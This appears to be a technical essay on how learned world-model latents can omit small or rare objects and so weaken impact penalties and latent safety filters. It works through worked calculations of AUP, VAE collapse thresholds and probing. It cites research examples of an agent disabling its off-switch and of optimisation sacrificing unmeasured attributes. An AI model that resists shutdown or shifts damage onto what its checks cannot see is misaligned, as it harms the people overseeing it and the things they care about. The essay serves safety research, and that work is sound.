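# What self-supervised world models leave out, and what that does to impact penalties

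## How a learned state feeds an impact penalty

A world model is a learned simulator that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, so it can try them out in the model before acting in the world. One neural network, the encoder, turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the latent. A second network predicts how the latent will change when the agent acts. Predicting a few dozen numbers takes far less computation than predicting every pixel. Engineers often train these networks with a self-supervised objective, a loss that needs only the observations and no human labels or reward.

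The impact penalty comes from a different literature, on the safety of agents that learn from reward. Designers subtract the penalty from the reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways the task did not call for. Researchers call such a change a side effect if people would object to it. Both lines of work apply to an agent that sees through a camera and has to act with care. This agent represents its surroundings with the latent instead of a list of objects, so a penalty computed from the latent depends on what the training objective preserved there.

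### From a camera image to a plan

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. A camera above the room takes a 64-by-64-pixel image, in which a vase on the floor covers 3 by 3 pixels. The robot's reward depends on how quickly it reaches the far wall and not on the vase, and the shortest path runs through the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses almost the same example, with an agent that must get from point A to point B. The camera adds a difficulty that the paper's version lacks, because the vase takes up only 9 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or about 0.2 percent.

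In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a well-known early version of the pipeline for a car-racing game. They shrank each frame to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers, and an encoder compressed these to a latent of 32 numbers. A second network took the current latent, the action and its own memory of earlier frames, and produced a probability distribution over the next latent. A controller with only 867 parameters chose the steering, acceleration and braking from the latent and the second network's memory, without receiving the image. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the encoder and the second network on 10,000 runs of random driving, without any reward; only the controller's training used the score. The system averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game, so a latent of 32 numbers can be enough for a task.

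A current design is LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train from raw pixels. Its encoder turns a frame into 192 numbers, and its predictor takes recent latents and an action and outputs the next latent. To plan, the agent also needs an image of the goal, which in the vase room would show the robot at the far wall. The steps are these:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents.
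2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of actions at random.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward, latent by latent, for a fixed number of steps.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between its last predicted latent and the goal latent, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates near them and repeats.
5. The robot carries out the first few actions of the winning sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

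After the first step, the calculation no longer uses pixels. An impact penalty would be added during scoring to count against actions that change too much, and it would be calculated from the same 192 numbers as the rest of the plan.

### What an impact penalty is for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists side effects among the field's practical research problems. A reward describes a task and leaves out nearly everything else, and an agent that maximises it will sacrifice anything left out for a tiny gain in speed. Designers could penalise damage to the vase, then the lamp, then the rug, but they would never finish the list. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain why a general penalty is a reasonable substitute. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so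 a large change to the present state is more likely to be unwelcome than not, though they call this a coarse approximation.

Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as the task reward minus a constant times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. They subtract a penalty instead of banning irreversible changes because some tasks require them. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but the second or two that the robot saves by walking through the vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

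Choosing a baseline is hard because each option has a flaw. If the baseline is the state at the start, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing what other people do. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, it lifts a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent that has earned its reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted. A third option compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, which removes both incentives. But Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing can be a bad baseline, since a car on a motorway would crash if the agent driving it did nothing.

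Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this step-by-step comparison in attainable utility preservation (AUP). They measure a change by what it does to the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilt paint with every goal that needs a clean floor, so the designer need not say that vases or floors matter. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give, the agent receives

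R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / |𝓡|) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here s is the state, a is the action, R is the task reward, and no-op is the action of doing nothing. 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary goals, and |𝓡| is the number of goals in it. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward.

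This example has two auxiliary goals, one that requires the vase to be intact and one that rewards standing by the door, with λ set to 0.6. The sum below uses invented values for the moment when the robot stands in front of the vase.

| Action | Task reward | Q, vase goal | Q, door goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Step forward, through the vase | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
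| Step around the vase | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

For the step forward, the two differences from doing nothing are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying their sum, 1.0, by 0.6/2 gives a penalty of 0.30, so the robot goes around. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the vase goal's fall from 0.9 to 0.0.

The 2019 paper divides by the total value of doing nothing (1.6 in the example) rather than by the number of goals, so the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. Both versions penalise gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off gains on almost every goal, and they wanted to penalise that.

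Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how much harder each state of the environment is to reach from the agent's present state than from the baseline. It averages this over all states, counting states that became easier to reach as zero. Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger.

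### From gridworlds to cameras

These penalties were developed in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square and receives the complete state from the program. The 2019 AUP experiments used five such boards. In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals, thirty by default, by assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and the agent kept a table with separate values for each state. A crate in a corner and a crate beside a wall are different states by construction, so the agent can always tell them apart, and random goals will almost surely value them differently. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agent the state directly. They used a perfect simulator to find the outcome of doing nothing and computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Later work often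 stayed in gridworlds. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), which rewards an agent for the future welfare of others in its environment, also tests the idea on a grid with a known, finite set of states.

Turner and colleagues added an encoder to AUP in 2020, when they moved from boards with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. Learning values for random goals over raw observations would have taken far too much experience, so they trained an encoder on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each view to one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The penalised agent had fewer side effects than the unpenalised one on all four tasks, but its auxiliary goal was now whatever that number happened to track.

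Robotics has moved in the same direction. A safety filter checks a robot's intended action and overrides it if it leads towards danger. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters that estimate danger from futures predicted by a learned latent model, and warns that errors in the model carry over into those estimates. Unlike an impact penalty, such a filter starts from a specified notion of danger, but it depends on the encoder in the same way. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can map a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent, and the filter then treats them alike.

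An impact penalty needs a state that omits most details but keeps the ones people care about. Lindner and colleagues report an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein against overly fine-grained state features. In a chaotic world, almost any action changes some detail, so a penalty on every detail would leave the agent unable to act. In a gridworld, the designer chooses which details to keep. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are. When an agent learns its state from pixels, the designer has already given up much of that control to the training objective.

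### Small, rare or irrelevant to reward

An object can be missing from a latent because it is small in the image, rare in the training data, or irrelevant to reward. All three can be true of the vase, but a training objective that fixes one problem may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

When the loss adds up errors over pixels, an object's size affects how much it can add to the total. The vase accounts for 27 of the 12,288 numbers in a colour frame, so an encoder limited to 32 numbers can lower its total error more by representing the walls accurately than by representing the vase.

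Rarity can take two forms. The vase may appear in only a few of the rooms in the training data, or it may appear in every frame but never break, so that the data contain no example of the change the penalty is meant to catch. The second form seems the harder one for side effects, since engineers have good reason not to collect many recordings of robots breaking things. How the data are collected also matters. Ha and Schmidhuber used random driving, and they caution that in harder environments an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned to navigate strategically.

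An impact penalty is meant to protect things the reward does not cover, such as the vase. If an encoder is trained partly to predict reward, that part of its training does nothing to make it represent the vase.

An encoder trained to reproduce images can keep irrelevant details and lose important ones. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls of a shooting game, which were of no use to the player, but failed to reproduce road tiles in a racing game, which the driver needed. They suggested training the encoder together with a model that predicts reward, so that it concentrates on the relevant parts of the image, though it would then need retraining for new tasks. This might well help the encoder capture the road tiles, but it would not help it capture a vase that has no effect on the reward.

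### Reading a latent with a linear probe

Researchers mostly use probes to find out whether the latent still contains information about the vase. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which became prominent in the study of language models. An engineer would collect several thousand images of the room, label each one "intact" or "broken", and run them through the encoder without training it further. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the latent, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is positive for intact vases and negative for broken ones. The engineer then tests the probe on images that were not used to train it.

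The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If the vase is intact in 95 percent of the images, always answering "intact" is right 95 percent of the time. Belinkov also describes comparisons with a network whose weights are random, which still passes on a good deal of information that a probe can pick up. Hewitt and Liang add another check, in which the engineer shuffles the labels and trains the probe again. If the probe still does well, it has memorised its training data, and its score on the real labels depends more on the probe than on the latent. Hewitt and Liang found this risk greater with non-linear probes than with linear ones.

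A linear probe can fail to recover a variable even when the latent contains it. Maes and colleagues probed several world models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block across a flat surface. For PLDM, an older model of the same family as LeWorldModel, the correlation between the block's true angle and a linear probe's estimate was 0.745. A small neural network given the same latents reached 0.972, so the latents did contain the angle, but in a form that no weighted sum could recover well. For LeWorldModel the two figures were 0.902 and 0.990. If a linear probe scores poorly on the vase, it would therefore be worth trying a stronger probe, along with the shuffled labels, before concluding that the latent omits the vase. This has some practical importance because the functions that estimate auxiliary values are usually neural networks and could in principle use a variable that a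 linear probe misses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that even a successful probe does not establish on its own that a model depends on the information the probe finds. The engineer trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so the probe can use information that the model does not. Belinkov cites experiments in which he and two colleagues gave every training example the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the resulting network. Similarly, the latent might encode the state of the vase even if none of the auxiliary values depend on it.

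To establish whether the auxiliary values depend on the information the probe found, the engineer has to intervene on the latent. The engineer could shift it along the probe's direction, from "intact" towards "broken", leave the rest of it unchanged, and recompute the values. If they do not change, the penalty will not protect the vase, however accurate the probe is.

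## Why a penalty cannot react to what the encoder drops

Suppose the encoder gives exactly the same latent for a room with an intact vase and the same room with a broken one. No probe on the latent can then tell the two rooms apart, and a penalty calculated from the latent alone is the same whether or not the robot breaks the vase. This holds for any training objective and any measure of distance. It assumes that the penalty has no other source of information, but AUP sometimes has one.

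### States that share a latent

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* sets out the argument as it applies to safety filters. If g(x) is the camera image of a state x, the encoder E maps that image to the latent E(g(x)). The fiber of a latent is the set of all states that produce it. If the encoder omits the vase, states where the vase is in the robot's path, against the wall, or in pieces can all belong to the same fiber.

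A fiber is contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one of its states and unsafe from another. Stepping forward breaks a vase in the path but does not harm a vase against the wall, so a fiber containing both states is contaminated for stepping forward. By the paper's Proposition 3, any rule that decides from the latent and the action alone is wrong in at least one of these states, because it receives the same inputs in both and so gives the same answer. A better classifier would not help, and neither would predicting future latents, since the prediction also starts from the current latent and the planned actions.

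The designer can still choose which kind of error the rule produces. A filter that blocks the forward step from this latent protects the vase, but it also stops the robot in rooms with nothing to break.

An impact penalty gives a number instead of a yes or no, and the proof carries over almost unchanged. Write the penalty as

P(x) = λ · d(E(g(x)), E(g(b)))

where x is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, d is any distance and λ is the penalty's weight. Let x₁ be the room after the robot's step with the vase intact, and x₂ the same room with the vase broken. If E(g(x₁)) = E(g(x₂)), then P(x₁) = P(x₂) for every choice of d, λ and b. The designer wanted P(x₂) to be larger.

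The penalty in this case need not be zero. Suppose each step changes the latent by 0.4 because the robot itself has moved. The penalty for a step is then 0.4λ, whether the floor ahead is empty or has a vase on it. If the penalty compares each step with doing nothing, a detour that takes two more steps than walking through the vase adds about 0.8λ to the total penalty. The robot is therefore penalised less for breaking the vase than for going around it, and a larger λ increases the difference.

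### The two cases in AUP

AUP compares Q-values for auxiliary goals rather than comparing latents. The auxiliary reward, the Q-function that estimates these values, or both may depend only on the latent.

In the first case, the auxiliary reward is calculated from the latent, but the Q-function reads the full state. Turner and colleagues seem to have built their SafeLife agent this way, since they trained the auxiliary rewards on shrunken game screens and used the game's internal state for all other learning. A reward calculated from the latent is the same for every state in a fiber, so it can't reward keeping the vase intact. Even thousands of random functions of the latent would therefore not include the vase goal, which supplied nearly all of the penalty in the earlier example. But the Q-value may still change when the vase breaks, because it adds up future rewards and the break may affect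 which latents the robot can reach later.

In this invented example, the auxiliary reward is 1 when the robot reaches a door behind it, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9.

| Action and result | Steps left to the door | Q | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.590 | 0 |
| Step forward, no vase there | 6 | 0.531 | 0.059 |
| Step forward, vase breaks, shards block the way back | 9 | 0.387 | 0.203 |
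| Step forward, vase breaks, shards block nothing | 6 | 0.531 | 0.059 |

The difference more than triples when the shards block the way back, although the latent contains neither the vase nor the shards. The difference is the same as for an empty floor if the shards block nothing. The penalty is for the longer route to the door, and it would be the same if the robot dropped a box that forced the same detour.

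Even this partial protection can disappear if the best way to collect some auxiliary reward involves breaking the vase. The robot would then break it one step later even after doing nothing, so both Q-values would reflect a broken vase. Turner and colleagues described this weakness in 2019 with an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at their default discount. They suggest using a model to compare outcomes several steps ahead. In 2020 they added that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

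If the Q-function also reads only the latent, it must give the same estimate whether or not a vase stands in the way, because the latent before the step is the same in both cases. Training pushes that estimate towards an average over the situations that share the latent. If 1 in 20 of them had a vase whose shards would block the way, the estimate for stepping forward would be about 0.95 × 0.531 + 0.05 × 0.387, or 0.524. The difference from doing nothing would be 0.066 in every room, instead of 0.059 in an empty room and 0.203 in a room with a vase.

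### The condition for total blindness

The condition for AUP must cover the future as well as the present. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, call two starting states indistinguishable if, under the robot's fixed policy, they lead to the same latents at every later time and so to the same actions. AUP depends on how well the robot could do under the best policy for each goal, so its condition must cover every sequence of actions the robot could take.

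If actions have predictable results, nothing calculated from latents and actions can detect the break when every sequence of actions produces the same latents from the broken state as from the intact one. No auxiliary reward based on the latent can then add up to a different total, even if the Q-function reads the full state. If some sequence produces a different latent, a record of latents and actions could in principle reveal the break, and an auxiliary value may register it. A distance penalty on the current latent misses the break much more easily, since the two states only have to share a latent at the moment of comparison.

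Mootz and colleagues prove that an encoder can drop safety-relevant information even when the world model is perfect. In their example, the state has two numbers, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second grows exponentially unless it starts at zero, and it never affects the first. A run that starts with the second number at zero stays safe forever, while one that starts with it slightly above zero becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Both runs produce the same constant latent, which the world model predicts without error, so its accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

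If the hidden number does affect the visible one, an engineer can calculate the hidden number from the visible one. The calculation divides by the strength of the effect, so a very weak effect magnifies any noise. Similarly, the shards reveal the broken vase only if they get in the robot's way often enough for a Q-function to learn from it.

Mootz and colleagues also simulated a cart balancing a pole, with an encoder that kept the pole's angle and speed but dropped the cart's position. Two runs had identical latents throughout, yet one cart ran off its track after 9.0 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. They then trained 60 small encoders on the cart, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position readable from the latent. The error in predicting latents averaged 1.29 for the encoders with the extra loss and 0.96 for the others, and the ranges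 overlapped. A low prediction error would therefore have been a poor way to find the encoders that kept the position.

### Where the vase gets lost

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that AUP and related methods assume a state representation good enough to calculate the change. They also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. An agent may observe that it has scratched a wall without knowing that people mind scratches. An impact penalty is designed to work without that recognition, but the agent must still observe the scratch, and the scratch must affect the calculation.

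The vase may be missing from the image, perhaps because it is behind a sofa. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calls this an estimation gap, as when a colour camera does not show how hot a pan is. A second encoder can't repair it because, by the second half of Proposition 3, two states that produce the same image produce the same latent in every encoder that reads only that image. The engineer needs another sensor, or a person who moves the vase first. Saisubramanian and colleagues call moving the vase environment shaping, and propose it for agents with a limited state representation.

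If the encoder drops a vase that the image shows, a second encoder reading the same image can recover it. An engineer could train one on examples labelled as safe or unsafe, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* does for a maze with a movable block. This makes an impact penalty less appealing, because someone has to decide which damage to label.

The vase may also be present in the latent but have very little weight in the distance or value that the penalty uses. In the maze, when the world model's training included safety labels, moving the block changed the latent by a median of 1.1 percent of the typical distance between different scenes. The latents before and after the move differ, so the proof from fibers does not apply, but a distance penalty would be about ninety times smaller for moving the block than for a typical change of scene. Without the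 labels, the median change was 0.0012 percent, and the paper treats the block as lost.

Multiplying λ by ninety would not solve this, because it would also multiply the penalty on every other change by ninety. Turner and colleagues found that their SafeLife agent stopped moving entirely when they raised λ too far, and the largest value they tried was fifty times their default. It would be better to change the distance, for instance by stretching the latent along the direction a probe uses to detect the vase. Adding an encoder would achieve little unless the penalty also gave that encoder's output more weight.

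### Why optimisation can make omitted things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that optimisation can systematically reduce an omitted attribute. This is more worrying than if the agent were merely indifferent to the vase and broke it only when it happened to be in the way.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and people prefer more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot maximises a proxy utility, which stands in for what people want but depends on only some of the attributes. Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under this optimisation, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy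 includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below 0 and each starts at 5, which reaches the limit and gives a total utility of 20. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement is highest when each of those is about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Maximizing it raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 and lowers total utility from 20 to 14.1.

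The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The paper's second theorem gives the condition under which the losses outweigh the gains. For any level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. It holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource, and the benefit of an extra unit relative to the resource it uses shrinks towards zero.

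These assumptions fit some side effects better than others:

- The omitted attribute has to compete with something the robot is optimising. A vase in the shortest path costs the robot time, but a vase on a high shelf does not, so nothing pushes the robot to break it.
- The attribute has to be able to fall a long way. A vase can break only once, which limits the loss. Pollution or wear across a whole building fits the theorem better.
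- The benefits have to diminish. If every second saved were worth as much as the last, trading other things for speed could remain worthwhile forever.
- The robot has to keep optimising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, total utility rises at first and falls later, so a weak optimiser, or one that people stop in time, may do no net harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss impact penalties as a possible solution in the same paper. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy matches what people want with those values fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large, unknown set of attributes. A penalty computed from the latent has this difficulty because it doesn't cover the attributes that the encoder leaves out.

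Such a penalty could even make the robot more likely to break the vase. Suppose the robot can reach the far wall equally quickly by shoving a chair aside or by going through the vase, and the latent includes only the chair. Without a penalty, the robot has no reason to prefer either route. Adding the penalty lowers its score for moving the chair but not for breaking the vase, so it goes through the vase. The theorems do not cover this case, because a penalty on change is not a proxy that always increases with its attributes. But the mechanism is similar, since in both cases the robot does better by shifting the damage to something its objective doesn't measure.

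### Damage that shows up in other variables

The best reply to this argument is that damage rarely changes only one thing. A broken vase may leave a puddle, scattered flowers and shards in the path, and a latent that omits the vase may include some of these. The AUP experiments give this some support. Turner and colleagues argued in 2019 that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that discouraged side effects. In practice, five were enough, and in SafeLife a single auxiliary reward worked. They suspect that the value of a state is strongly correlated across goals, so that destroying something useful for one goal tends to reduce the value attainable for many others.

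This is a reasonable guess, but it does not establish much about encoders that drop objects. The 2019 agents worked from the complete state, and the Q-function in SafeLife apparently did too. A simple account based on correlated values also does not explain why SafeLife agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, a result that surprised Turner and colleagues.

The correlation they describe also depends on the agent's own abilities. It should be strongest for damage that limits what the robot can do next, such as a blocked corridor or a crate stuck in a corner. If the robot crushes a family photograph, the damage may matter a great deal to the owner without affecting any route the robot might take.

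Human feedback can sometimes make up for what the encoder drops. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent given such feedback may only need to observe the conditions that lead to a side effect. If the vase always stands on a certain rug and the latent includes the rug, a robot could learn from feedback to keep off the rug. This would stop working if someone moved the vase.

Optimisation may also weaken these correlations. A penalty on blocked routes gives the robot a reason to keep its routes clear, which it can do without keeping the vase intact. If hitting the vase from the front scatters shards across the floor, while hitting it from the side leaves them against the wall, the penalty would favour hitting it from the side.

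## Reconstruction gives small and rare objects little weight

A very common way to train an encoder is to add a second network, the decoder, which rebuilds the image from the latent. The pair is called an autoencoder. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image match the original as closely as possible, and the usual measure of closeness is the squared error at each pixel, added up over the image.

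Every pixel counts the same in this sum, so the small vase has little effect on it. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) calls the loss from neglecting a small part of the state "almost negligible", and adds that such models mostly capture large, static regions. Even a loss that small could be enough to make the model keep the vase if nothing competed with it. One kind of autoencoder explicitly penalizes information in the latent, and in its simplest form we can calculate exactly which objects reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh that penalty.

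### A price on information

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the latent, and training draws that number at random from the bell curve they define. The loss for an image x is

L = ‖x − D(z)‖² / (2σ²) + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here z is the latent, D(z) is the decoder's image, and the first term is the squared pixel error divided by 2σ². The constant σ² is the decoder noise, the variance in each pixel that the model treats as random. In the second term, q(z|x) is the bell curve the encoder produces for this image, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve that is the same for all images. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's curve is from the standard one. If the encoder produces the standard curve for every image, the divergence is zero and the latent contains no information about the image. The weight β is 1 in an ordinary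 VAE, and designers choose another value in a β-VAE.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder on squared error plus a KL term. The KL term limits how much the latent can hold, but they accepted this limit because the term also makes the world model more robust when the predictor produces unrealistic latents.

A trained VAE often leaves some of its latent dimensions unused, which is called posterior collapse. Many researchers blamed the KL term. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) showed that the decoder noise alone can cause it. If the noise variance σ² is large, the model can treat a real difference between images as noise, and storing that difference in the latent doesn't improve the training objective.

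### The variance threshold

Lucas and colleagues analysed a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Each number in its latent then controls one fixed pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together. Let λ be the variance of the training images along one such pattern. The decoder multiplies the latent number by a weight w, which gives the pattern a variance of w², and the noise adds σ². The model fits the data best when its total variance equals the real one:

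w² + σ² = λ, so w² = λ − σ²

If λ is smaller than σ², no weight satisfies this equation. The best choice is w = 0, and the latent omits the pattern.

The loss gives the same answer. With β = 1, leaving the pattern out costs λ/(2σ²) on average, since its whole variance remains as error. Keeping it reduces the error to σ², which costs ½, and adds ½ ln(λ/σ²) for the information. The two costs are equal when λ = σ², and above that point keeping the pattern is cheaper. For any other β, dividing the whole loss by β gives an ordinary VAE with decoder noise βσ². A pattern therefore survives only if

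λ > βσ²

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same condition for collapse. Information theory has a matching rule for compressing random signals, called reverse water-filling. The best code sets one level of error for the whole signal, uses no bits for components whose variance is below that level, and reduces every other component's error to that level.

The length of the latent sets a second limit. A latent of 32 numbers can hold at most 32 patterns, and in the linear model these are the ones with the largest variance. If training adjusts σ² along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance, σ² settles at the average variance of the patterns left out. This removes the first limit in many cases, but the vase's pattern must still be among the 32 with the largest variance.

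### The vase in numbers

The following is a model calculation, not a measurement. Take greyscale images with brightness from 0 to 1, and suppose the vase covers k pixels, changes each of them by c, and is present in a fraction p of the frames. The variance along the vase's pattern is

λ = k · c² · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. With k = 9 and c = 0.5, a vase present in half of the frames has a variance of 0.56. For comparison, a lighting change that makes all 4,096 pixels brighten and darken together with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a variance of 4,096 × 0.0025, or 10.2. The table uses a decoder noise of 0.04 and β = 1.

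| Change in the image | Variance | Multiple of the threshold | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the whole room | 10.2 | 256 | Yes |
| Vase present in half of the frames | 0.56 | 14 | Yes |
| Vase missing from 1% of frames | 0.022 | 0.56 | No |
| Vase broken in 0.1% of frames, same contrast | 0.0022 | 0.056 | No |
| Vase never broken in the data | 0 | 0 | No |

The calculation treats the patterns as independent directions, which is nearly true. The vase and the lighting overlap in 9 pixels, and correcting for the overlap changes the vase's variance by about 0.2 percent.

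At this noise level, rarity matters more than small size. Even a single pixel with this contrast would survive if it changed in half of the frames, since its variance would be 0.0625. A break that appears in one frame in a thousand would have to change about 160 pixels to survive, and a break that never appears is lost at any size. The last two rows matter most for an impact penalty.

Size matters more at a higher noise level. Lucas and colleagues observe that many public implementations fix σ² at 1. On the scale used here, the model would then drop even the vase that is present in half of the frames. Such a vase would have to cover more than 16 pixels at the same contrast to be kept.

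Moving objects are also at a disadvantage. If the vase is in every frame but is equally likely to be in any of 100 separate places, its variance spreads over 99 patterns, each with a variance of about 0.0225, and the linear encoder keeps none of them. The calculation is too pessimistic here, because a real encoder is not linear and could store the position in two numbers. But it also ignores the difficulty of learning such a compact code from a weak training signal.

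The linear model's result is more encouraging for objects that survive. At a noise of 0.04, removing the vase present in half of the frames moves the latent by about 1.9, while a one-standard-deviation change in the room's brightness moves it by 1.0. The KL term pulls every surviving number towards the same scale, so the vase's small area no longer reduces its effect on the latent. A distance penalty on this latent would be large for removing this vase but zero for removing one just below the threshold.

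Lucas and colleagues tested how well the linear analysis predicts the behavior of ordinary, non-linear VAEs. They trained VAEs with 200 numbers in the latent on images of handwritten digits, and counted a number as collapsed if its KL divergence from the standard curve stayed within 0.01 for at least 99 percent of the images. With σ² fixed at 10, 90 percent of the numbers collapsed, compared with 27 percent at 1, 3 percent at 0.1 and none at 0.01. These noise levels are not directly comparable with the 0.04 above, because they had transformed the pixel values first. On photographs of faces the trend was less regular, with 81 percent collapsed at 10, 3 percent at 1, 33 percent at 0.1 and none at 0.01.

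Letting training adjust σ² helped less than the linear theory predicts. On the digits, runs that started with σ² at 10 ended near 1.3 and still had 74 percent of their numbers collapsed, compared with 27 percent for runs that started at 0.001. These experiments support the link between noise and unused capacity, but they don't track individual objects, so they can't confirm that small objects are lost first.

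### From one image to a sequence

Dreamer is a widely used family of agents that learn to act inside a world model trained by reconstruction. Its model has a memory, which it updates from the previous state and action. From this memory it predicts the next latent before the new image arrives, and the encoder then corrects the prediction using the image. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, write out the loss of the current version, DreamerV3, as a sum of four terms at each time step:

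L = L_recon + L_pred + 1.0 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

The first term is the error in rebuilding the image, and the second is the error in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The last two terms both measure the KL divergence between the latent predicted from memory and the latent corrected by the image. L_dyn trains the prediction to match the corrected latent, while L_rep pulls the corrected latent towards the prediction with a tenth of the weight. Neither has any effect while the divergence is below 1, so the image can add a small amount of information to the latent at each step without being penalised.

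In a plain VAE, the KL term penalizes all the information the latent holds about the image. In Dreamer it penalizes only what the memory failed to predict, which ought to favour a vase that stays in one place. The vase adds to the KL term once, when it comes into view, and the decoder can use that information in every later frame. In the linear calculation, 20 frames with the same vase multiply its variance by 20. The variance of the vase that is missing from 1 percent of the data then rises from 0.022 to 0.45, far above the threshold of 0.04. A break would also add to the KL term only once, provided the training data included enough breaks.

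This advantage depends on the memory learning to store information about the vase, and experiments with small objects suggest that it often does not.

### How small is too small

Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder kept the wall bricks and lost the road tiles. This fits the variance threshold, since walls can fill much of the screen. But the two results come from different games with latents of different lengths (64 numbers for the shooting game and 32 for the racing game), and Ha and Schmidhuber did not vary the size of anything.

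In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) tested Dreamer on Reacher, a simulated task in which a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The target's position is random but stays fixed for the whole episode. Dreamer did much worse when the target was given only as coordinates than when it was drawn in the image. They attribute this to how many numbers each version adds to the loss. The coordinates add at most three, while a drawn target adds three colour values for every pixel it covers.

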